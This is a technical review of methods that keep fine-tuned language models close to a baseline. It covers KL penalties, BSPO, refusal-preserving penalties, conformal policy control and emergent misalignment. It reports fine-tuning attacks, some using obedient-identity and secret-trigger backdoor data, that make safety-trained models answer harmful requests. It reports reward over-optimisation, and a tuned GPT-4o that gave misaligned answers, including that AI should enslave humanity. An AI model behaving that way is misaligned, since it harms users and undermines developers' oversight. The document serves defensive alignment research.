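Dai and colleagues trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. The policy was Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared BSPO with PPO, both with and without a KL penalty, two kinds of ensemble, and a method that caps the proxy score.

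BSPO reached the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes. Its proxy and gold scores both kept rising, whereas with most of the other methods the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low throughout under BSPO but rose sharply under the traditional methods as over-optimisation began.

The comparison with KL penalties of different strengths is the most relevant to a global constraint. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only close to the starting model, while BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger divergences. Unlike the penalties in the 2022 experiments on over-optimisation, BSPO seems to change the gold score at a given divergence, which supports the idea that where a policy moves matters as well as how far. (BSPO can also keep a KL term in the reward, so a developer doesn't have to choose between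 them.)

The gold model is itself a reward model and may share some of the proxies' faults. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses beat the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for an ensemble that used the lowest of its scores and 46.8% for PPO without a KL penalty. The test didn't include PPO with a KL penalty, which is the most important comparison here.

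### Loosening the penalty where the baseline is unsure

BSPO either accepts a token or rejects it. Other methods vary the strength of the penalty by token, but their designers disagree about which tokens need the strongest penalty.

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) loosened the penalty where the baseline is uncertain. They trained an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Before reinforcement learning, this baseline model solved 49% of sums in which both numbers had eight digits. It usually failed at a few tokens where it had to copy the extra digit but treated the number as if it were shorter. The baseline was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

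They multiplied the KL penalty at each token by

$$\left(1-\frac{H(s)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

where *H*(*s*) is the entropy of the baseline's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *H*_max is its largest possible value. The expression in brackets is 1 when the baseline is certain and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. With *k* at 150, as in their main test, the multiplier works almost like a switch. A certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of the penalty, 0.99 keeps 22%, and 0.87 keeps practically none.

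According to the paper's main text, the new penalty works significantly better than the standard one. In an appendix that averages nine runs, it is only slightly better for *k* from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. At *k* = 10,000, performance dropped drastically. The evidence for a benefit is therefore weak, although the model was more likely to copy the extra digit correctly with the new penalty. Under the standard penalty, it often returned to its original probabilities.

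This rule helps a model explore when the reward is reliable. A program can check whether a sum is correct, so letting the policy try any option at an uncertain token carries little risk. With a learned reward, the baseline's uncertainty is a poor reason to relax the penalty. On the drug question, the baseline begins with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and *k* at 150, the rule would remove more than 99% of the penalty on that first word, even though the preference data contain only three relevant comparisons. Vassoyan and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't account for uncertainty about the baseline model itself or correct the baseline's overconfidence.

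### Tightening the penalty on important words

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, argue for the opposite. Their method, AttentionPO, changes DPO, whose implied reward is β times the logarithm of a response's probability ratio. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, and AttentionPO gives each one a weight *a*ₜ:

$$\text{implied reward}=\beta\,|y|\sum_t a_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

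The weights add up to 1, and |*y*| is the number of tokens, so equal weights make the method the same as ordinary DPO. To find the weights, the method asks the starting model which of two responses is better and measures the model's attention to each token as it gives its verdict. It does this with the responses in both orders and averages the results. Words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False" received some of the largest weights.

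The paper argues that important words need a stronger penalty because they dominate the implied reward and are therefore the most likely to be over-optimised. The strength of the penalty varies widely between tokens. In one training set, preferred responses averaged 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in each had an average weight of 0.124, about 33 times what it would be if all tokens were weighted equally.

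But in DPO the same weight also increases how strongly each comparison changes a token. The push on a token's log-probability is β|*y*|*a*ₜ times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong preference, so the heaviest token gets about 33 times the average push. This push shrinks as the model learns the preference, but slowly, because the experiments used a β of only 0.005. If training made the heaviest token in the preferred response ten times as likely and changed nothing else, the probability of the wrong preference would fall only from 0.50 to about 0.41. So AttentionPO probably changes important words more than ordinary DPO does, despite the stronger penalty. Huang and colleagues also say that the policy learns more from these words.

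The method did well on general benchmarks. With two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by 12 and 27 percentage points. Its lead over SimPO, a strong rival method, was at most 4 points. These results suggest that it helps to identify the words that matter, but they can't show that a stronger penalty on those words helps, because the same weight also strengthens the training signal.

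The weights also depend on more than the state, because the judge reads both complete responses. The same word after the same text can receive a different weight if the later text or the other response differs.

### Protecting the words that begin a refusal

A developer may trust the baseline on one kind of behaviour but want to change another. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own data to summarise conversations, without wanting to change how it responds to dangerous requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that models' refusals depend heavily on their first few tokens. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that a safety-trained Llama 2 model answered from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

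To prevent this, they gave each position in the response its own penalty strength βₜ. The loss for each token is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)$$

βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Dividing by βₜ avoids the problem with AttentionPO, because every token gets the same push at the start of training as in ordinary fine-tuning. The push then weakens as a token becomes more likely than under the baseline. When a token is about seven times as likely, the push is 4% of its original size at βₜ = 2, 54% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.1.

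The table shows the results for Llama 2. The second type of attack used training data that taught the model to be absolutely obedient. The third used data that taught it to answer harmful requests that contained a secret trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered, ordinary | Harmful requests answered, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
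| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

These effects are large, and the constraint removed little of the improvement from fine-tuning except in mathematics, where it removed about a quarter. With a second model, Gemma, there was no loss in mathematics. The rule makes sense here because data about summaries contain no evidence that refusals should change. But it relies on position in the answer instead of an assessment of that evidence, and it barely protects decisions the model makes later in its answer.

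Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, chose particular tokens instead of positions. They compared a safety-trained model with its untuned version on harmful questions and selected the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average, including "I", "cannot" and "but". To check that these tokens mattered, they raised the tokens' probability in the untuned model as it generated text. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they did the same with random tokens, it was 35.0%.

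Their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty only to the model's relative preferences among these 50 tokens, at every position in the response. They report that a penalty on all tokens was either too weak to preserve refusals or so strong that the model couldn't learn the new task. With PACT, accuracy on the new task was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and attacks succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 13.50% to 29.50% on another. The tests covered four model families, three tasks and training data that were up to 10% harmful.

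PACT multiplies the baseline's probabilities by each word's importance before comparing them with the new model's. If the baseline gave two listed words equal probability and one had twice the importance, the penalty would pull the model towards a ratio of two to one. This may help preserve refusals, but the penalty can also push the model away from the baseline even when the data don't support a change.

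### How each rule would treat one word

The methods differ in direction partly because they have different purposes. BSPO and AttentionPO address unreliable rewards, Vassoyan and colleagues address exploration, and the last two methods aim to preserve refusals. The table applies each rule to the first word of the answer to the drug question.

| Method | What sets the constraint | Effect on the first word |
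|---|---|---|
| BSPO | Whether the reward data make the token plausible | None, since "Yes" and "No" are both plausible |
| Certainty-weighted KL penalty | How certain the baseline is | Removes nearly all of the penalty |
| AttentionPO | How much attention the model pays to the token when judging | Average weight, because the method resets the weight of the first token |
| Position-based penalty | How early the token comes | Stronger penalty than on most of the answer |
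| PACT | Whether the token is on the list of 50 | Protection only if the word is on the list |

The position-based penalty comes closest to what we want for this prompt, but it would protect the opening of a cover letter just as strongly. None of the five rules accounts for how many comparisons the data contain for each kind of prompt.

### A separate β for each comparison

DPO also allows a developer to give each comparison its own β, which could depend on how much evidence there is for that kind of prompt. Suppose people prefer response B to response A with probability *p*, and the developer has many judgements of this pair. The DPO loss is then smallest when

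$$\log\frac{\pi(B)/\pi_b(B)}{\pi(A)/\pi_b(A)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* at 73%, the right-hand side is 2 for β = 0.5, so training would multiply the odds of B over A by 7.4. For β = 5, the right-hand side is 0.2, and training would multiply the odds by 1.2. A high β would therefore keep the model near the baseline on the drug question, while a low β would let it improve its cover letters.

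This works less well with one judgement per pair, which is common in preference data. The observed preference is then 100%, which makes the right-hand side infinite for every β. On that pair alone, a higher β slows the later stages of training but never sets a limit. It also speeds up the first step, because the initial gradient on the log-probabilities has size β/2. A developer who wants β to act as a constraint would have to collect repeated judgements, smooth the labels or divide the loss by β, as Qi and colleagues did.

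### Constraints that change during training

Some methods vary the constraint over time instead of over states. An adaptive KL controller raises the penalty coefficient β when the average divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below. But at any given time β is the same for every prompt, so the controller has the same weakness as any other limit on average divergence.

Dai and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, constrained PPO. It starts with trial runs without a KL penalty to find the proxy score at which the gold score begins to fall. The main run then adjusts the balance between reward and KL divergence to keep the proxy score near that point. The method held the proxy score there, but the gold score kept changing and training was unstable. The trial runs also require gold scores, and developers who train on human preferences rarely have enough of them.

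## Can a finished model be held back as far as the evidence requires?

The constraints described so far limit a policy while it trains. A developer can instead train the model freely, then use held-out data to decide how much of the change to deploy. The developer doesn't need to predict where the reward model will fail, because labelled responses measure how well the finished model behaves. They still have to collect enough labels of the right kind.

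### Testing a candidate on old data

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum performance and a failure probability δ. The probability that their algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. It uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is below the minimum, the baseline stays in place. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this rule to driving and uses the current policy's estimated performance as the minimum. If that estimate is too low, a candidate worse than the current policy can pass.

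The baseline collected the data, so the algorithm has to work out how the candidate would have performed without running it. The same three researchers describe a way to do this in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The usual tool is importance weighting, which multiplies each logged reward by the candidate's probability for that response divided by the baseline's:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

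In the example of the question about combining two uncommon drugs, the baseline refers the user to a pharmacist 90% of the time and answers outright 10% of the time, while the candidate refers 10% of the time and answers outright 90% of the time. Each logged referral gets a weight of 0.11 and each outright answer a weight of 9. If pharmacists always rate referrals 0.7 and outright answers 0.5, a log of 90 referrals and 10 outright answers gives an estimate of 0.52, which is the candidate's true average.

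The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Ten responses carry 90% of the weight, and the number of outright answers in a log of 100 typically varies by about three. This variation alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.13. With a hundred new responses from the candidate, the standard error would be 0.006.

A strict lower bound must also allow for the largest possible weight. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 150 ratings of the candidate's own responses but about 12,000 ratings of the baseline's. Bounds based on a t-test or on resampling the data need fewer ratings, but they hold only approximately, and *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe". *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defends the t-test because averages of many observations are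 roughly normally distributed. This defence is weakest when a few observations have most of the total weight.

Importance weighting has a large advantage over SPIBB because it needs no model of the environment. Its guarantees therefore extend to problems with infinitely many states, as Laroche and colleagues point out.

Repeating the procedure adds risk because every round is another chance to accept a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the total failure probability at no more than 2δ. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to *k*δ for *k* rounds. With δ at 0.05, the bound reaches 50% after ten rounds.

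### Why long responses make the weights unstable

Over a long response, the weight compounds from token to token, just as it did from step to step for agents that use tools. Suppose the baseline gives two tokens equal probability at every step, and the candidate gives one of them a probability of 55%. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. After 500 tokens, the KL divergence is only 2.5, but the average squared weight is 145. Dividing the number of logged responses by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of direct observations, so 10,000 logged responses are equivalent to about 70. At 2,000 tokens, the average squared weight is about 440 million, and the same log provides almost no information.

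(The average squared weight is the coverage coefficient from the theory of pessimism. Poor coverage therefore makes a policy hard to evaluate as well as hard to train.)

For one kind of policy the problem largely disappears. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, study best-of-*n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses from the baseline. If no two responses tie, a response that outscores a fraction *F* of the baseline's responses has a weight of

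$$n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

With *n* = 4, the top response has a weight of 4 and the median response a weight of 0.5. The weight never exceeds *n*, however long the response is. A developer can estimate *F* by sampling from the baseline and comparing scores. Best-of-32 also has a KL divergence of about 2.5, but with it, 10,000 logged responses are worth about 600 direct observations instead of 70.

Schweisthal and colleagues use this to choose *n* from logged data with one true reward per prompt. They predict the reward of the best-of-*n* response with a fitted model, then correct the prediction using the weighted errors on the logged responses. Their cautious rule picks the *n* with the highest lower bound on improvement over the baseline. If no bound is positive, it picks *n* = 1, which is the baseline itself. The bounds hold for all candidate values of *n* at once, so searching among them doesn't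 invalidate the result, although the guarantee is exact only in the limit of large datasets.

The score alone can't determine which *n* to choose. On a set of school mathematics problems, the selected answer's score kept rising with *n*, while accuracy peaked and then fell. But the rule chooses the same *n* for all prompts, so it adjusts how far the policy departs from the baseline overall, but not where it departs.

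### Testing the candidate's own responses

A language model developer can evaluate a candidate model by having it write thousands of responses that no user reads and then scoring them, whereas a hospital can't try a new treatment policy on patients just to evaluate it. The developer therefore doesn't need importance weights unless the reward depends on users' reactions.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a method around such a test. They train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. They then train the language model to maximise reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost (the average plus a multiple of its standard deviation) below a threshold. Using a pessimistic estimate makes the finished model more likely to pass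 the later test.

For the test, the candidate answers held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the average cost:

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here *C̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, *m* is the number of prompts, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 2% of a standard deviation, so the test is far less demanding than the importance-weighted one.

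The theorem guarantees that the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a model above the cost threshold. The guarantee assumes that the average score is normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of 30 safe results in a row. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials provide no evidence that the test catches bad models. The pessimistic training seems to have kept the models safe. In another experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the algorithm met all five thresholds, whereas an earlier method called Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran this experiment only once per threshold. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the algorithm's responses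 to Safe RLHF's for helpfulness (55 wins, 30 losses) and for harmlessness (46 wins, 29 losses).

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues train it only on comparisons, which don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a threshold of zero may not separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so a model can meet it even if a few of its responses are very harmful.

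The test also accepts or rejects the whole model. If the candidate is slightly too harmful, the developer loses all of its improvements.

### Capping the new model's probabilities

Conformal policy control, by Prinster and colleagues, can deploy part of a change. It takes any finished model, including one that would fail a safety test, and limits each response's probability to *c* times the baseline's. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

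$$\pi_c(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi(y\mid x),\;c\,\pi_b(y\mid x)\}}{\psi_c(x)}$$

where ψ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. The table shows the result for the drug question, where the baseline's probabilities are 0.9 for a referral and 0.1 for an outright answer, and the finished model's are 0.1 and 0.9.

| *c* | Referral after the cap | Outright answer after the cap | Sum (ψ) | Final probability of an outright answer | Final probability relative to the baseline's |
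|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 9.0 |

The result is the baseline at *c* = 0.111 and the finished model at *c* = 9. Between those values, the final ratio exceeds *c* because rescaling divides every capped probability by ψ. A developer who took *c* = 2 to mean "at most twice as likely as before" would underestimate the final ratio by a factor of more than three.

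### Choosing the cap from data

To choose *c*, the developer needs responses from the baseline, each labelled with a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*. The loss might be 1 if a response contains a false medical claim and 0 otherwise. The developer also sets a limit α on the average loss. In the simplest case, with one round of data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a *c* so small that the capped policy equals the baseline.
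2. Weight each logged response by the capped policy's probability for it divided by the baseline's.
3. Add an imaginary response with the largest possible loss and the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, raise *c* and return to step 2.
5. At the first *c* that fails, stop and use the last one that passed.

The imaginary response stands for the model's next response, whose loss nobody knows yet. The direction of the search matters because the average loss can rise and fall as *c* grows. A developer who tried every value and picked the most aggressive one that passed would tend to pick one whose true risk is higher than its measured risk. Stopping at the first failure prevents this.

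Suppose every prompt is the drug question and α is 0.05. The log contains 90 referrals with no false claims and 10 outright answers, two of which contain a false claim. At *c* = 0.2, each outright answer has a weight of 1.67, and the weighted average loss, including the imaginary response, is 0.049, which passes because it is below α. A much higher *c* fails, so the deployed model answers outright 17% of the time. With ten times as many logged responses in the same proportions, the imaginary response matters less, and the model could answer outright 24% of the time. So the cap loosens as evidence accumulates, unlike a KL penalty with a fixed β.

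### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the deployed policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\;B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

The last term accounts for choosing *c* from the data. Here the stability parameter ε is an upper limit on the expected relative change in *c* when one observation in the data is replaced with another. In the example, a third false claim among the ten outright answers would lower *c* from 0.20 to 0.14, a relative change of about 40%. Most replacements would barely change *c*, so the expected change is much smaller. If ε were 0.03, the guarantee would be an average loss of at most 0.079 instead of 0.05.

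The theorem requires the baseline's average loss to be at most α. It makes no assumption about how the finished model was trained and needs no estimate of how each response would turn out, whereas SPIBB's theorem needs good estimates for every state-action pair that the policy may change. However, when the data come from several rounds of deployment, the exact weights take too much computation because they involve every order in which the observations could have arrived. The researchers instead treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, and the theorem does not cover these approximations.

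The guarantee is also weaker than the one from Chittepu and colleagues, because it averages over the calibration data. An expected loss of 5% could mean that nine calibration logs in ten produce a policy with a 2% loss and the tenth produces one with a 32% loss. A high-probability guarantee limits how often such bad outcomes occur, but it usually requires more caution.

### Writing a response under the cap

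Nobody can compute ψ for long text, since it is a sum over all possible responses. Rejection sampling avoids the need. The finished model drafts a response, and the system accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{c\,\pi_b(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right\}$$

If the system rejects the draft, the model writes another. On the drug question with *c* = 0.2, the system accepts every referral but only one in 45 outright answers, so each response takes about eight drafts. When *c* is small, it is more efficient to let the baseline write the drafts and adjust the acceptance rule, which here takes fewer than two drafts per response.

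This method needs many drafts when responses are long. At *c* = 1, the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two models' distributions. In the earlier example of small differences at every token, the overlap is about 25% at 500 tokens and 2.5% at 2,000. A heavily trained model can differ from its baseline far more than in that example. Prinster and colleagues also describe a sampler that compares each draft with the previous one. It avoids a global limit on the ratio but matches the capped policy only after many steps.

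### What the experiments tested

The experiment closest to ordinary language model use didn't test the cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and Prinster and colleagues removed the low-confidence claims. They chose the confidence threshold with a related procedure that also searches from cautious to aggressive settings. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this loss. For example, if an answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and a true one with confidence 0.8, a threshold of 0.85 removes only the true one.

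The procedure kept the average loss at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, so the results depend on the accuracy of those labels.

A second experiment applied the cap to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples it will learn from. The finished policy favoured the records a statistical model was most uncertain about, in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers invented a rule that made unusual records likely to be infeasible. The cap kept the share of infeasible choices at the 20% target while prediction errors still fell. In some cases they were lower than without the cap.

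The only experiment that capped a language model used one with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens. The task imitates protein design, where certain neighbouring tokens make a sequence infeasible. After repeated training with DPO, over 80% of the uncapped model's sequences were infeasible. The cap controlled that share directly, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit of 60% may suit a search for new molecules, where a failed attempt wastes only one evaluation, but a developer worried about medical advice would need a limit many times lower. These experiments don't show that the cap works for a conversational model writing answers of ordinary length.

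### One cap for every prompt

The cap acts on each response separately, but *c* is the same for every prompt. Suppose that on another prompt the baseline gives two responses 50% each and the finished model gives them 60% and 40%. At *c* = 2, this prompt gets the finished model's probabilities in full, while the drug question gets only part of the change. The drug question is held back more because the two models differ more on it, not because it is about drugs. A request for a cover letter with the same probabilities would be held back just as much, however many labelled letters the data contain.

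The limit on loss also applies only to the average over all prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts are drug questions and no other prompt ever leads to a false claim. The finished model answers drug questions outright 90% of the time, and a fifth of those answers contain a false claim. False claims appear in 18% of its responses to drug questions, up from 2% for the baseline, but in only 0.9% of all its responses. With 2,000 logged responses and a limit of 5%, the procedure estimates an average loss of about 1.3% and deploys the finished model without restriction.

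In the same example, if drug questions rose to 40% of prompts, false claims would appear in 7.2% of all answers, which is over the limit. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts in what users ask and recalibrating.

They also note that guarantees for particular contexts require further assumptions or more caution. One option is to choose a separate *c* for each kind of prompt, using only the labels for that kind. This would turn the cap into a coarse state-by-state constraint. Because of the imaginary response, even the baseline would need at least 19 labelled responses for each kind of prompt to pass a 5% limit, and at least 99 to pass a 1% limit. These minimums assume that the logs contain no false claims, and they leave no room for the policy to change.

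A low loss also doesn't mean that the answers are good. The theorem doesn't cover reward, so a capped policy can meet its limit and still be less helpful than the baseline. A developer could address this by defining the loss as one minus a response's rating and setting α slightly above the baseline's average loss. Apart from the stability term, this gives the average guarantee of safe policy improvement, where the allowed shortfall ζ is the difference between α and the baseline's average loss.

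The procedure does not restrict behavior that the loss doesn't measure. For example, if the loss counts only false claims, an answer that contains none but omits a dangerous interaction between two drugs has a loss of zero. A finished model that learned to give such answers would pass at every value of *c*, and the procedure would deploy it in full.

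## Does a constraint hold in situations that training never visits?

SPIBB keeps the baseline's behaviour in a poorly observed state by copying a row of probabilities from one table to another, which changes nothing else. A language model computes every probability from the same parameters instead of storing them in separate rows, so training on cover letters can also change its answers about drugs. The KL penalty covers only the prompts sampled during training and the text used with them. If those prompts include no drug questions, the penalty does not measure changes in the model's answers to such questions.

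### How training on one prompt changes another

A model with two adjustable parameters is enough to produce this effect. Suppose each prompt has two features, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the log-odds of response B over response A are

$$\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}=\log\frac{\pi_b(B)}{\pi_b(A)}+\theta_1h_1+\theta_2h_2$$

Both parameters start at zero. The cover letter has features (1, 0), and the question about combining two uncommon drugs has features (0.6, 0.8), so the prompts are different but related. As before, the baseline gives B a probability of 0.1 on both, and the reward model scores B one point higher on the cover letter. With β = 0.5, training moves θ₁ to 2 to raise B's log-odds on the cover letter by 2. This also raises B's log-odds on the drug question by 1.2.

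The table adds a third prompt, with features (0, 1). An anchor is a prompt outside the task on which training also penalises divergence from the baseline. Here the penalty is strong enough to prevent any change.

| Training | θ₁, θ₂ | B on the cover letter | B on the drug question | B on the third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cover letters, β = 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
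| Cover letters, β = 2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.5, drug question as anchor | 2, −1.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.5, both other prompts as anchors | 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Raising β still loses most of the improvement to cover letters. Anchoring the drug question avoids this loss, and the developer needs only the question, not ratings of its answers. But the change in θ₂ that protects the drug question disturbs the model's answers to the third prompt. If the developer anchors that prompt too, the model can no longer learn anything.

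Real networks have far more parameters, but they can also run out of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small English models on Spanish while penalising divergence on text each model had written beforehand. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left and could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English.

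A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the baseline running after deployment. Conformal policy control does this, so its cap applies to any prompt a user sends. A system that routes some categories of prompt to the baseline also keeps it running. Constraints that act only during training lack this protection.

### Where a penalty would have to apply

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on it. If π₀ is the policy before the new training and π the policy after it, their performance on an earlier task satisfies

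$$|J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where *B* is the range of the reward and *H* is the maximum number of tokens in a response. *D̄* is the average KL divergence per token between the two policies, on the earlier task's prompts and the text that π₀ writes for them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 500 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 0.16.

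The divergence on the new task's prompts doesn't appear in this bound. Luo and colleagues argue that it can substitute for *D̄* only when the two tasks' prompts are similar enough. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model trained to predict the next token had fully learned the old task, its loss on that task rises by exactly the expected KL divergence between its old and new predictions there.

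### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, is striking evidence that behaviour can change far from the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the tuned version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. In response to one philosophical question, the tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity.

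Shared parameters are a plausible cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activations shifted in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts.

Sharing parameters doesn't explain why training doesn't limit the bad behaviour to one domain. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming narrowly misaligned, and is a more stable solution. In the two-parameter model, likewise, the change that also affects the drug question is shorter (length 2) than the one that doesn't (length 2.5).

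In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early often prevented it. In models fine-tuned on medical data, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

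### A KL penalty during narrow fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad advice on law, medicine and security. They trained on 5,400 of the 6,000 examples in each dataset. They then asked each model eight open-ended general questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

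One defence added a KL penalty with a strength of 0.1, computed on the harmful training examples. Another used no penalty and instead mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless conversations. The researchers chose conversations that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and they removed refusals because these had made the tuned models less coherent.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. The last three columns cover new questions from the training domain, where more bad answers mean the model learned more of what its customer was teaching it.

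| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: mixed data | Domain: no defence | Domain: KL penalty | Domain: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty worked better than the two-parameter model would suggest. It reduced misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90%, although training never measured the divergence on those questions. On questions within the domain, it reduced misaligned answers by 31% to 62%.

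Some of this difference is expected, because shrinking every change in log-odds by the same proportion reduces a rare behaviour more than a common one. But on the medical data, a uniform reduction that lowered the domain figure from 52% to 36% would have left general misalignment at about 12%, whereas the actual figure was 1.6%. The penalty therefore seems to have steered training towards a narrower solution. Perhaps becoming generally malicious also changes the model's predictions for many tokens in the training answers where the task doesn't require a change, and the penalty discourages those changes.

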